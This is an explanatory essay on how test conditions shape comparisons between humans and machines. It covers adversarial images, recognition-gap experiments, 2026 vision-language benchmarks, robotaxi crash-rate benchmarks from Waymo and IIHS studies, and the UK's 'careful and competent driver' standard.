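When a camera misses a lane line, it can be hard to tell whether the software lacks an ability or whether the paint, light and exposure time were unfavorable. In a laboratory, researchers can change one condition and keep the others fixed. Most of the experiments below used still pictures and asked whether machines process images as people do, not whether the machines are safe. But the experiments show how much test conditions can create or hide a gap between people and machines.

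### Performance and competence

A system's *performance* is what it does in a particular test, while its *competence* is what it is able to do, which the test may not reveal. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" performs badly but knows the right verb form, whereas someone who has never learned Mandarin fails to understand it because they lack the competence. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to machine vision in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020).

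Firestone borrows his method from researchers who study infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists put on puppet shows for them, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they evidently expected things to fall. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees might fail to speak English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the underlying ability.

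Firestone proposes matching the constraints on humans and machines when comparing them. Researchers can give the machine a human limitation, such as blur at the edges of vision, or give people a machine's limitation, such as having to pick from a fixed list of answers. Where neither makes sense, they can give each side its own version of the task, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and children with stickers. Separate versions come closest to the four-way comparison, because each side then works in conditions that suit it.

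### Guessing what a machine will answer

An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a model err. Some of these images look like meaningless patterns to people, yet image-recognition networks confidently label them as familiar objects. Researchers took this as a sign that the networks see in an utterly alien way. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, suspected that the answer format was partly responsible. A network that must choose from a fixed list can label a picture "bagel" but can't describe it as a golden blob that looks a bit like a bagel.

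They therefore gave people the same restriction. Two hundred online participants saw 48 patterns that had fooled AlexNet, an influential early network. Each pattern came with two labels, AlexNet's own and one taken at random from the other patterns, and participants guessed which was AlexNet's. They were right 74% of the time, where chance would give 50%. 98% of participants did better than chance, and people tended to choose AlexNet's label for 45 of the 48 patterns.

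A random label is often easy to reject, so in the next experiment people chose between the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". 91% of participants still picked the first choice more often than chance, but the share of patterns for which people tended to pick it fell to 71%. When another group saw all 48 labels at once, the network's label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The results were much the same when the researchers didn't mention a machine and just asked people what each picture was.

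Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disputed how much Zhou and Firestone's results prove. They reanalysed the data, ran five experiments, and found that agreement between people and machines was weaker than it had seemed and depended on the choice of images and the design of the test. Counting how many participants beat chance can also make agreement look stronger than it is, because someone who beats chance slightly counts as much as someone who nearly always agrees with the machine. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that people could decipher images with tiny changes spread over every pixel. The answer format seems to explain some, but not all, of the machines' strange answers.

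A badly chosen test can underrate people too. Engineers had produced garbled audio that triggered commands in speech-recognition software, and reported that no listener could transcribe it. For *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) ran five experiments with 100 people each, using less demanding tasks than transcription. Listeners could tell the garbled speech from the same clips played backwards, supply the last word of a familiar phrase, and answer simple sums. Someone who catches only "9-1-1" in a burst of noise may still realise that their phone is about to call emergency services.

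### Altered pictures that sway people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) constrained both the machines and the people. They put a layer that imitates the blur of the human eye in front of ten image-recognition networks, then searched for small changes to a picture that would make the networks mistake a cat for a dog, a spider for a snake, or broccoli for cabbage. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of a random pattern, and pressed one of two buttons to say what they had seen.

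To check whether people did worse on altered pictures merely because any alteration spoils a picture, the researchers also showed pictures with the same alteration added upside down. The flipped version changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers of two networks that had not been used to design it, while the unflipped version fooled those networks 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the unflipped version. In a further test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They picked the answer that the alteration aimed at more often than chance.

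Later work from Google and Google DeepMind used much fainter changes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) first describes an experiment like the one above, also with 38 people. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the designed alteration than with the flipped one. The researchers then removed the time limit. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each altered towards a different object, and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. The photograph might show something unrelated, such as an omelette, so the question made little sense.

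In one of these experiments, with 389 participants, the faintest alterations changed no pixel by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. People chose the copy that the alteration favoured on 52% of these trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A neural network given the same kind of choice picked the favoured copy 85.3% of the time.

Images altered to fool machines also influence people, but the effect is tiny. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, explain that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, and that people still saw the original object clearly when machines no longer identified it. People and machines are both sensitive to certain patterns in images, but machines are far more so. A mark on a road sign could make a machine misread the sign even if it hardly affects any driver.

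### A gap that disappeared

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) revisits a 2016 experiment in which Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped and blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. Recognition tended to fall sharply at a particular step. The size of this drop is called the *recognition gap*, which is 0.7 if 90% of people recognise one crop and 20% recognise the next smaller one. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machine-vision algorithms on the same crops. Ullman's group concluded that human vision relies on features and processes that the algorithms lacked.

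These crops, however, were the ones at which people's recognition dropped sharply. Funke and colleagues instead searched for crops using a network called BagNet-33. Their program started with a whole photograph, tried smaller and blurrier versions, kept whichever one the network recognised best, and stopped when the network gave the correct answer a probability below 0.5 for every smaller version. On these new crops, the network's average gap was 0.99. In one case, the probability it gave for glasses fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in a single step.

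A search that stops at the edge of recognition will always find some drop there, though that was equally true of the search with people. The figures also aren't perfectly comparable. The human gap is based on how many people recognised the crop, whereas the network's gap is a change in its confidence, and BagNet-33 was not one of the 2016 algorithms. Still, the original conclusion clearly went too far. Another group had found that people show only a small gap on images that a machine selects, and nobody would infer from this that human vision lacks something essential to recognition.

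This is close to a small four-way comparison. People and machines each show a sharp drop on their own crops and a shallower one on the other's. They depend on different details, so the choice of pictures determines which side looks peculiar.

#### Same or different

Firestone's main example of a gap between people and machines that remains under fair testing was a puzzle about whether two shapes are the same. Nine networks had performed at or near chance on these puzzles. People learned one such puzzle from six examples, while the best network still failed after a million. Firestone concluded that the difference was probably deep, because poor eyesight, missing answer options or a human-centred choice of pictures couldn't explain it.

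The networks were small, however, with at most six layers. Funke and colleagues used ResNet-50, a much deeper network already trained on a large collection of photographs, and it reached high accuracy on all 23 puzzles after 28,000 training images. Firestone regarded this result as an inefficient, brute-force solution. With only 1,000 images, ResNet-50 did worse on same-or-different puzzles than on puzzles about position. Funke and colleagues reply that it is unfair to compare how many examples people and networks need, because people come to the puzzles after a lifetime of looking at things.

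When choosing between repairs, whether the failure went away matters more than whether the solution was elegant. A change to the model fixed the small networks' failure, which no matching of test conditions would have done.

### Vision models in 2026

The networks in those experiments are now outdated. Today's *vision-language models* take pictures and text as input and reply in words, so they no longer have to choose from a fixed list of labels. This largely removes one of the constraints that Firestone worried about, but some gaps between people and machines remain very large.

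*GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine local cues into a whole. Three models and two people answered the same 60 questions and were scored the same way. The people averaged 66.67%, while Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.33% and GPT-5.5 18.33%. Two people are a small sample, but a larger group answering the wider set of questions averaged almost the same, at 66.43%. The gap also depended on the task. In one family of tasks the best model scored 88.24% against 71.43% for people, and in another people led by 88.57% to 17.54%.

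*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions in 17 tasks, such as counting faces, regions or shapes that occur only once. Researchers tested six leading models at their highest effort settings. The best, GPT-5.5, answered 9 questions correctly, with none correct in 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 answered 3 correctly. Three people averaged 96.1%, and the lowest score among them was 94.1%. This sample of people is also small, but the gap is too large to depend on which three the researchers recruited.

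These results come from models of mid-2026 and may not hold for their successors. Giving people and models the same questions also doesn't put them under all the same constraints. For example, a person looking for an object in a crowded picture can keep looking until they find it. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and other models on classic search displays for which psychologists already had data from tens of thousands of human trials. People stayed almost perfectly accurate as the displays filled up because they took longer. For models, the paper uses the number of tokens (pieces of text) generated during reasoning as a rough equivalent of time. A useful follow-up in Firestone's spirit would let models enlarge parts of a picture, or allow people only one brief look, and measure how much of the gap between people and models remains.

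The comparison also depends on the form of the question. In *AppCon-Bench* (2026), a study of material appearance, people were significantly better than models at matching a sample to a reference, but most of the larger models did at least as well as people when there was no reference. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) scores 45 models on how closely their answers match people's answers in published experiments, with the agreement among people as the ceiling. A model can be right more often than people while agreeing with them less, so accuracy and resemblance to people need separate scores.

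### The idealised human

Matched conditions don't help much if researchers misjudge human abilities. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) argues that critics of machines often define intelligence by human abilities while also exaggerating how good those abilities are, a bias he calls *anthropofabulation*. They exaggerate partly by assuming that people think independently of "subtle environmental scaffolding". For example, researchers have tested children on the lap of someone they knew and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, then attributed the difference in results to species.

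Buckner disputes the count behind the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people. By the usual count, an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes has seen one example. But human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, which makes 6,000 to 7,200 views in ten minutes, and the brain can replay them many times during sleep. Buckner thinks tens of thousands of examples would be a fairer count. His objection to counting only one is sound, but the exact number is debatable, since successive views of one toy are much alike and teach less than pictures of thousands of different toys.

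Buckner's defence of the machines' answers to adversarial images is bolder. He cites experiments in which networks trained only on such images classified ordinary photographs well. The faint patterns they respond to therefore carry real information, which people may miss because their perception is less acute. On this view, the machine's answer may not be a mistake. That could matter for a theory of intelligence, but it matters less to a driver whose car has misread a stop sign, and Buckner accepts that adversarial images remain just as much of a security threat.

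#### Bias in tests of language models

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) make a related argument about the models behind chatbots. They define competence as a system's capacity to meet a task's standard under fair testing conditions, and describe two ways human-centred testers can miss it.

*Auxiliary oversight* means overlooking that something other than the ability in question caused a failure. In one study, people had beaten language models at complicated nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received no preparation at all. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. Giving a model too little room to reason can also cause a failure,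 much as a student may fail at mental arithmetic but succeed with pen and paper. (A badly designed interface can handicap an AI agent in a similar way.)

*Mechanistic chauvinism* means dismissing a successful method because people don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that if a model has learned a general way of adding numbers, it can add, even if its method differs from the one taught in schools. This seems right, provided somebody has checked that the method is general.

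A model's defender can always attribute a failure to another auxiliary factor, such as too few examples, a poor prompt or too little computation. If every such explanation were accepted, no failure would ever count against the model. Millière and Rathkopf therefore propose studying the model's internal workings as well as its answers. In small networks trained on arithmetic, researchers have found memorised answers partly overriding the output of a sound general method. Such evidence is much better than an excuse invented after the test, but it is hard to get for a large commercial model.

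### Pictures taken by people

The laboratory evidence supports some steps of the argument about human-tuned settings better than others. People were already known to misperceive things, though it is striking that alterations designed to fool machines can sway people too. The recognition-gap experiment is the best evidence on whether human-tuned settings handicap machines, because it showed that a test had accidentally favoured people, but it used crops of photographs. None of these experiments examined whether designers had compensated for human errors, and none altered a road, a room or a warehouse and measured people and machines before and after. They make the argument more plausible but do not show that the handicap is large outside a laboratory.

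Machines learned from the human world, though people who make this argument also tend to treat them as newcomers to it. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that the standard training sets consist of still images curated by human photographers. People usually photograph something they find interesting, put it near the middle and wait for decent light. A network trained on such pictures is partly tuned to human settings and has an advantage on tests made of similar pictures.

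The advantage shrinks when scenes differ from those people usually photograph. Firestone mentions a network that labelled an overturned school bus on a wintry road as a snowplough. People rarely photograph such a scene, but a vehicle on the road may have to recognise it. The machine's handicap thus depends partly on its training, which a developer can change without changing the road. Many networks, for instance, relied on texture and labelled a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. They began to rely on shape after researchers trained them on pictures in which texture did not help identify the object.

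Millière and Rathkopf consider a related objection, that human thinking is the natural standard for models that learned from human data. They agree that research has to start there, but deny that a model must resemble people to count as competent. A delivery robot or a braking system does not need to resemble a person, but it does have to work on streets among people, who must be able to predict what it will do.

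### A fair test and a safe deployment

Firestone explicitly distinguishes comparing minds from building useful machines. A researcher who wants to know what a system is capable of removes constraints that limit its performance, but someone deciding whether to put the system on a road has to leave those constraints in place because it will face them there.

Zhou and Firestone give the example of a speed-limit sign altered so that a car reads 45 as 75. A psychologist might fairly defend the software's competence by pointing out that it had to choose a number and couldn't report that the sign looked odd, but the car would still speed up. Reasoning time raises the same problem. A model that answers correctly after five more seconds of computation has the competence, but a car at 60 mph will have travelled 440 feet in that time.

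High scores can mislead in the same way. Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it got 99.95% right, compared with about 88% for people. When they changed the colour or thickness of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance. People who saw white lines instead of black ones scored about 91%. A buyer who looked only at the original test would have chosen the network without knowing that such changes would make it fail.

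*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) proposes that an evaluation of an artificial system should suit the domain in which the system works and predict how well it will do its task there. The paper is about awareness, broadly understood as how well a system takes in information and uses it to act, but the same requirement applies to a camera. Laboratory results can overstate or understate how suitable a model is for a particular job. For example, a model that can't count overlapping shapes may be adequate for reading one large label under the steady lights of a warehouse, as long as it is used only there.

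Fair tests still help whoever has to fix a failing machine locate the fault. If a classifier errs only because it must always name something, its developers can let it answer "none of these" and have the vehicle slow down when it does. If it errs because it is too small, as the networks given the same-or-different puzzles were, they need a better model. If it does well on sharp pictures but fails on those its camera takes at night, the remedy could be a better camera or a brighter road marking, and the choice depends on cost, coverage and who pays.

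## Crash rates of robotaxis and human drivers

A *robotaxi* is a taxi with no human driver. Robotaxis have now covered enough miles on American streets for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Researchers can't make both drive under the same conditions, so they have to correct for the differences. Their choice of corrections can change the result a great deal.

### Building a comparison

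A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, and either number can be misleading. American robotaxi companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Until June 2025 they had to report almost any physical contact, whereas human drivers often don't report minor damage such as a dented door. Researchers therefore focus on crashes that are recorded fairly reliably for both groups, such as those that injure someone or set off an airbag.

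They also have to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each driver, but it would look twice as bad when compared with one crash in 200 miles. Waymo explains this problem on its safety page, and gives the national figures for 2022 as 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

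Robotaxi mileage is harder to get because NHTSA does not require companies to report it. In December 2025, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues noted in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that only one company had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. That company was Waymo, which employed all five of them. Without mileage, a rise in incidents may only reflect a growing fleet. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats incident reports as a way to spot safety events, and studies that include mileage as stronger evidence for comparisons.

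The human crash rate used for comparison is called the *benchmark*. Researchers usually calculate it by dividing the number of crashed vehicles in police records by government estimates of traffic in the same area. National averages are a poor substitute because driving environments, vehicle ages and definitions of crash severity differ, as *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out.

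Police records are also incomplete. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so researchers can estimate the total number of injury crashes by dividing the recorded number by 0.68.

#### Adjusting for where the miles were driven

An invented example shows why location matters. People crash 6 times per million miles downtown and once per million miles on freeways. They drive 20% of their miles downtown and 80% on freeways, so their average is (0.2 × 6) + (0.8 × 1) = 2 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi that drives only downtown and crashes 3 times per million miles has half the human crash rate for those streets, but its rate is 50% higher than the human average.

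The same mistake can make a robotaxi look safer than it is. A robotaxi that drives only on freeways and crashes 1.5 times per million miles has a crash rate 25% below the overall human average, but 50% above that of human drivers on freeways.

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, dealt with this by dividing cities into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculating:

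benchmark = Σ(m × λ) / Σm

Here m is the robotaxis' mileage in a cell, λ is the human crash rate in that cell, and Σ means a sum over all the cells. In the invented example, the downtown robotaxi drives only where λ is 6, so the benchmark is 6.

The researchers, who also worked at Waymo, applied the formula to 21.9 million miles of the company's driving. This raised the human benchmark for police-reported crashes by 38% in San Francisco, with a 90% *confidence interval* (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of 35% to 41%. The benchmark rose by 14% in Phoenix (13% to 16%) and 21% in Los Angeles (18% to 24%). It rose because Waymo's cars drove disproportionately in areas where people crash a lot. Earlier, the adjustment had lowered the San Francisco benchmark, because most of Waymo's first 100,000 miles there were in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes.

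### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's employees have done much of the research. A team led by John Scanlon published benchmark crash rates for human drivers in the counties where the company operates, and *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, later extended them to freeways. Another team, led by Kristofer Kusano, compared Waymo's crash rates with the benchmarks. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate was 55% lower than the human benchmark for police-reported crashes and 80% lower for crashes with injuries. The team repeated the comparison at 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types.

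By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. These are its latest results, in crashed vehicles per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

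The figure for serious injuries is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. Injury crashes of any kind are more common, with about 183 compared with an expected 1,024, so the interval is narrower, at 79% to 85%.

These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark, such as a poor estimate of how many crashes people fail to report. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the injury benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The advantage in the airbag comparison, which has no such correction, is also 82%. Unreported crashes therefore can't account for most of the difference.

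Waymo's advantage varies with the type of crash. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected. They were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and these made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### Independent checks

The main independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. To account for unreported crashes, the researchers removed trivial crashes from the robotaxi data rather than adding crashes to the human data. They read the companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a well-known brand. Only 22% of the 736 usable incidents met this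 test, even counting doubtful cases.

Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for people driving in the same urban areas was 4.06, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). The study isn't fully independent, since Waymo supplied the mileage and two of the researchers had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. But the researchers judged the crashes themselves, and a different method gave a similar result.

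The results for individual cities are much less certain. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because it is based on two crashes.

In San Francisco, the result depends heavily on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's rate of 1.56 crashes per million miles with a human rate of 2.40 for the wider urban area, including Oakland, so Waymo's rate was 35% lower. Chen and colleagues put the human rate in San Francisco County at 5.86, or 8.08 after weighting it by where Waymo's cars drove. Waymo's rate would be 73% or 81% lower than those benchmarks, though this calculation is rough because the two teams used slightly different years and vehicles. In Phoenix, the choice barely matters because the benchmarks are 4.63 and 4.91.

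Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the weak result in San Francisco. The choice of area probably matters too, because taxis that work in the dense centre should be compared with human drivers in the centre. Waymo very likely does better than human drivers there, but a precise percentage deserves little trust.

The IIHS data also provide almost no evidence about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes during the study, but at the human rate it would have had only about one.

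#### Other companies

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes that automated driving systems (ADS) and human drivers have, instead of their crash rates, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. This comparison can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

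Jang also exposed a weakness in the federal reports, which rely on companies to describe their own crashes. Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions, and it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact indicated that the robotaxi was the striking vehicle. Jang therefore relied on the points of contact for the rear-end result.

Waymo's good results do not apply to robotaxis in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers, while those of Cruise, then owned by General Motors, crashed significantly more often. Cruise stopped operating cars without human drivers in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

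### Biases in both directions

The comparisons are unfair to machines in some ways and generous to them in others. Researchers can measure only some of these biases.

| Source of bias | Whom it favours | Can researchers measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signs, signals and conventions made for people | People | Not from crash records |
| Robotaxis working on busier streets and later at night | People, if uncorrected | Streets yes, hours only roughly |
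| Companies choosing where and in what weather to drive | Machines | Place and road type yes, weather poorly |
| Detailed maps and remote help | Machines | Not from public data |
| Newer, well-maintained vehicles | Machines | Partly, from insurance claims |
| Robotaxis with nobody inside | Machines, in injury counts | Partly |
| Drunk, tired and distracted people in the benchmark | Machines | Only by estimation |

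The disadvantage robotaxis face on roads designed for human drivers is the hardest to measure. Crash records from today's cities cover only half of the four-way comparison, because none of these studies includes a city that rebuilt its streets for robotaxis and counted crashes before and after.

Researchers can at least look for signs of particular handicaps. For example, drivers expect the car in front to brake as a person would. If robotaxis often braked in ways that surprised them, they might rear-end robotaxis more often than other cars. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human drivers' cars, although the confidence interval runs from 65% less to 3% more. So if this handicap exists, it doesn't seem to outweigh whatever Waymo's cars do to avoid such crashes.

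The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo because its cars do a larger share of their driving at night. Waymo drove 40.5% of its San Francisco miles between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1% for human drivers. Chen and colleagues used traffic estimates from 2016 to calculate that correcting for the time of day alone would raise the benchmark for police-reported crashes by 7%. Waymo's current figures omit this correction for lack of data.

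#### What helps the machines

The newness of Waymo's cars seems to explain little of their advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo's property-damage claims were 88% lower than those for all human-driven cars and 86% lower than those for the latest-generation ones. Its bodily-injury claims were 92% and 90% lower, respectively.

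Empty cars have a larger effect. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang calculated that this accounts for about 42% of the gap between human-driven and driverless cars in the share of crashes that cause an injury. It affects the headline IIHS figure much less, since that figure includes crashes without injuries. Avoiding injuries because a car is empty is still a real benefit, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge, unless empty cars add so much traffic that they cause more crashes.

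Nobody outside Waymo can isolate the effect of maps or remote help on its crash rate. Analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, which leaves no unmapped driving for comparison (Quartz, 2026). Federal crash data don't distinguish between a person who steers a car remotely and one who only advises it. Weather probably matters less, because Waymo's cars drive in fog and rain, and conditions severe enough to stop them are fairly rare in their current cities.

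The effect of a robotaxi service's maps and remote staff matters for predicting how its software would perform in an unmapped town, but the risk to a pedestrian in Phoenix depends on the whole service.

#### Sober drivers

Leaving drunk drivers out of the benchmark is difficult because nobody records how many miles people drive while drunk. Suppose, with invented figures, that drunk driving makes up 5% of miles and 30% of crashes. Sober drivers then drive 95% of the miles and have 70% of the crashes, so their crash rate is 74% of the average. A robotaxi with a crash rate 68% below the average would still crash about 57% less often per mile than sober drivers.

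The researcher Noah Goodall estimated the crash rate of a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. According to Scanlon and colleagues, he used studies that record everyday driving to estimate how much riskier ordinary driving is than this ideal, then adjusted the overall crash rate. On the IIHS figures, a model driver would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver to match Waymo. Some people may drive that well, but an estimate of how many depends on how strictly one defines careful driving.

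### Careful and competent drivers

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a demanding human standard for self-driving vehicles. It requires ministers to publish safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. According to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". They must also aim to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

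According to the Department for Transport, "careful and competent" was already the legal benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely. This benchmark is higher than the average across all drivers, who include people who are drunk, distracted, or capable but careless.

The government published draft principles for consultation in June 2026. Its paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), recalls three standards that the Law Commissions, the official law-reform bodies, had considered earlier:

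- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

The draft sets the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had considered this too low for machines with better sensors and faster reactions. The government replied that nobody had defined a higher standard that it could measure, and that a stricter British rule would delay vehicles that might prevent crashes. A planned United Nations regulation, expected to take effect in early 2027, uses the same standard.

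American reactions to the IIHS study show a similar disagreement. A Streetsblog USA headline called the safety bar set by human drivers "way too low". Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, complained in the Colorado Department of Transportation's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people had expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record.

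#### Behaviour first, crash rates later

The British draft turns the standard into behaviour that examiners can test: controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. It adds requirements specific to machines, such as staying within the places and conditions the government has authorised. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, which would compare the machine with a person who drives well enough to start training as a driving examiner.

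Testing behaviour makes sense before launch because a new company has no useful crash record. At a human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a fleet as safe as human drivers has about a 5% chance of driving 14 million miles without one. A company would therefore need to drive at least that far without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its fleet was safer than human drivers.

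However, the government also assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This may be wrong, since a machine can pass a driving test and then fail in a situation that no examiner thought to include because people handle it easily. The authorities will need crash rates to check this assumption, and the Act requires the government to assess the performance of automated vehicles every year.

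The effect of robotaxis on public safety depends on which drivers they replace. Suppose average drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, careful drivers have 2 and a robotaxi has 3. Injuries fall if the robotaxi replaces average drivers and rise if it replaces careful ones, such as good professional taxi drivers. A regulator should compare robotaxis with careful drivers when deciding what to allow on the road, and with the drivers they replace when estimating the effect on public safety. Waymo points out that public data on taxi and ride-hail drivers are not good enough for such comparisons across a wide range of outcomes.

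The principles are not yet in force. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the final version is due before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a transport-technology industry body, supports the draft as a sensible foundation. Members of Parliament debated the rules on 25 November, when the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that regulators would keep monitoring vehicles once they were on the road. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, reports that the motor industry's professional institute complained that the draft sets no requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate these vehicles. A vehicle that was careful and competent when tested may no longer be so after a careless repair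 to its sensors.

### Bystanders on the roads that exist

Decisions about what may drive on public streets should hold robotaxis to the same safety standard as human drivers, though a developer might argue that robotaxis deserve some allowance because the roads were made for people. The usual reason is that bystanders need protection on the roads that exist, however unfair the comparison. If a robotaxi misses a flickering signal and hits a cyclist, the cyclist is no less injured because the signal suited human eyes. The developer can ask the city for a better signal, but the cyclist shouldn't have to accept more risk until the city installs one.

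By the same reasoning, a robotaxi's safety record should include the full benefit of good maps, sober driving and new brakes if what matters is the danger on real streets. This weakens the common objection that these advantages make Waymo's figures an unfair comparison with human drivers. Keeping a safer vehicle off the road would expose bystanders to more danger from human drivers.

Injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists need to be counted separately, though, because total injuries could fall even if robotaxis halved those among car passengers but doubled those among cyclists. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, 86% fewer that injure cyclists and 82% fewer that injure motorcyclists, so its own data show no such shift in risk. The IIHS study found only three Waymo crashes involving cyclists, too few to confirm the result for that group. The confidence interval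 runs from 0.38 to 3.69 times the human rate.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody, such as when Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin. A regulator that waited for such behaviour to show up in injury statistics would leave children at risk until then.

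## Reflective clothing and automatic braking

Most cars still have a human driver, but many also have *automatic emergency braking* (AEB), which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. A pedestrian crossing a dark road is safest if both the driver and AEB detect them. Reflective clothing helps the driver see them, but tests in the United States and Germany have found that it can stop AEB from working.

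### Why strips on the limbs help drivers

Like the glass beads in road markings, reflective fabric sends a car's headlight beam back towards the car. But a driver may see a bright patch on a dark road without realising it is a person, since it could also be a sign or a bin. Strips on the wrists, ankles and other joints help because people can recognise a human body from the movement of a few points.

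The Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson demonstrated this ability in the 1970s. He attached small lights to the main joints of people in dark clothes and filmed them so that only the lights showed. Viewers saw a meaningless cluster of dots while the people stood still, but immediately saw a person once the walking started. Psychologists call this *biological motion perception*.

Later researchers applied the idea to road safety. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) cites several studies, including Balk and colleagues (2008), in which reflective material on the limbs and joints made pedestrians more conspicuous to drivers at night.

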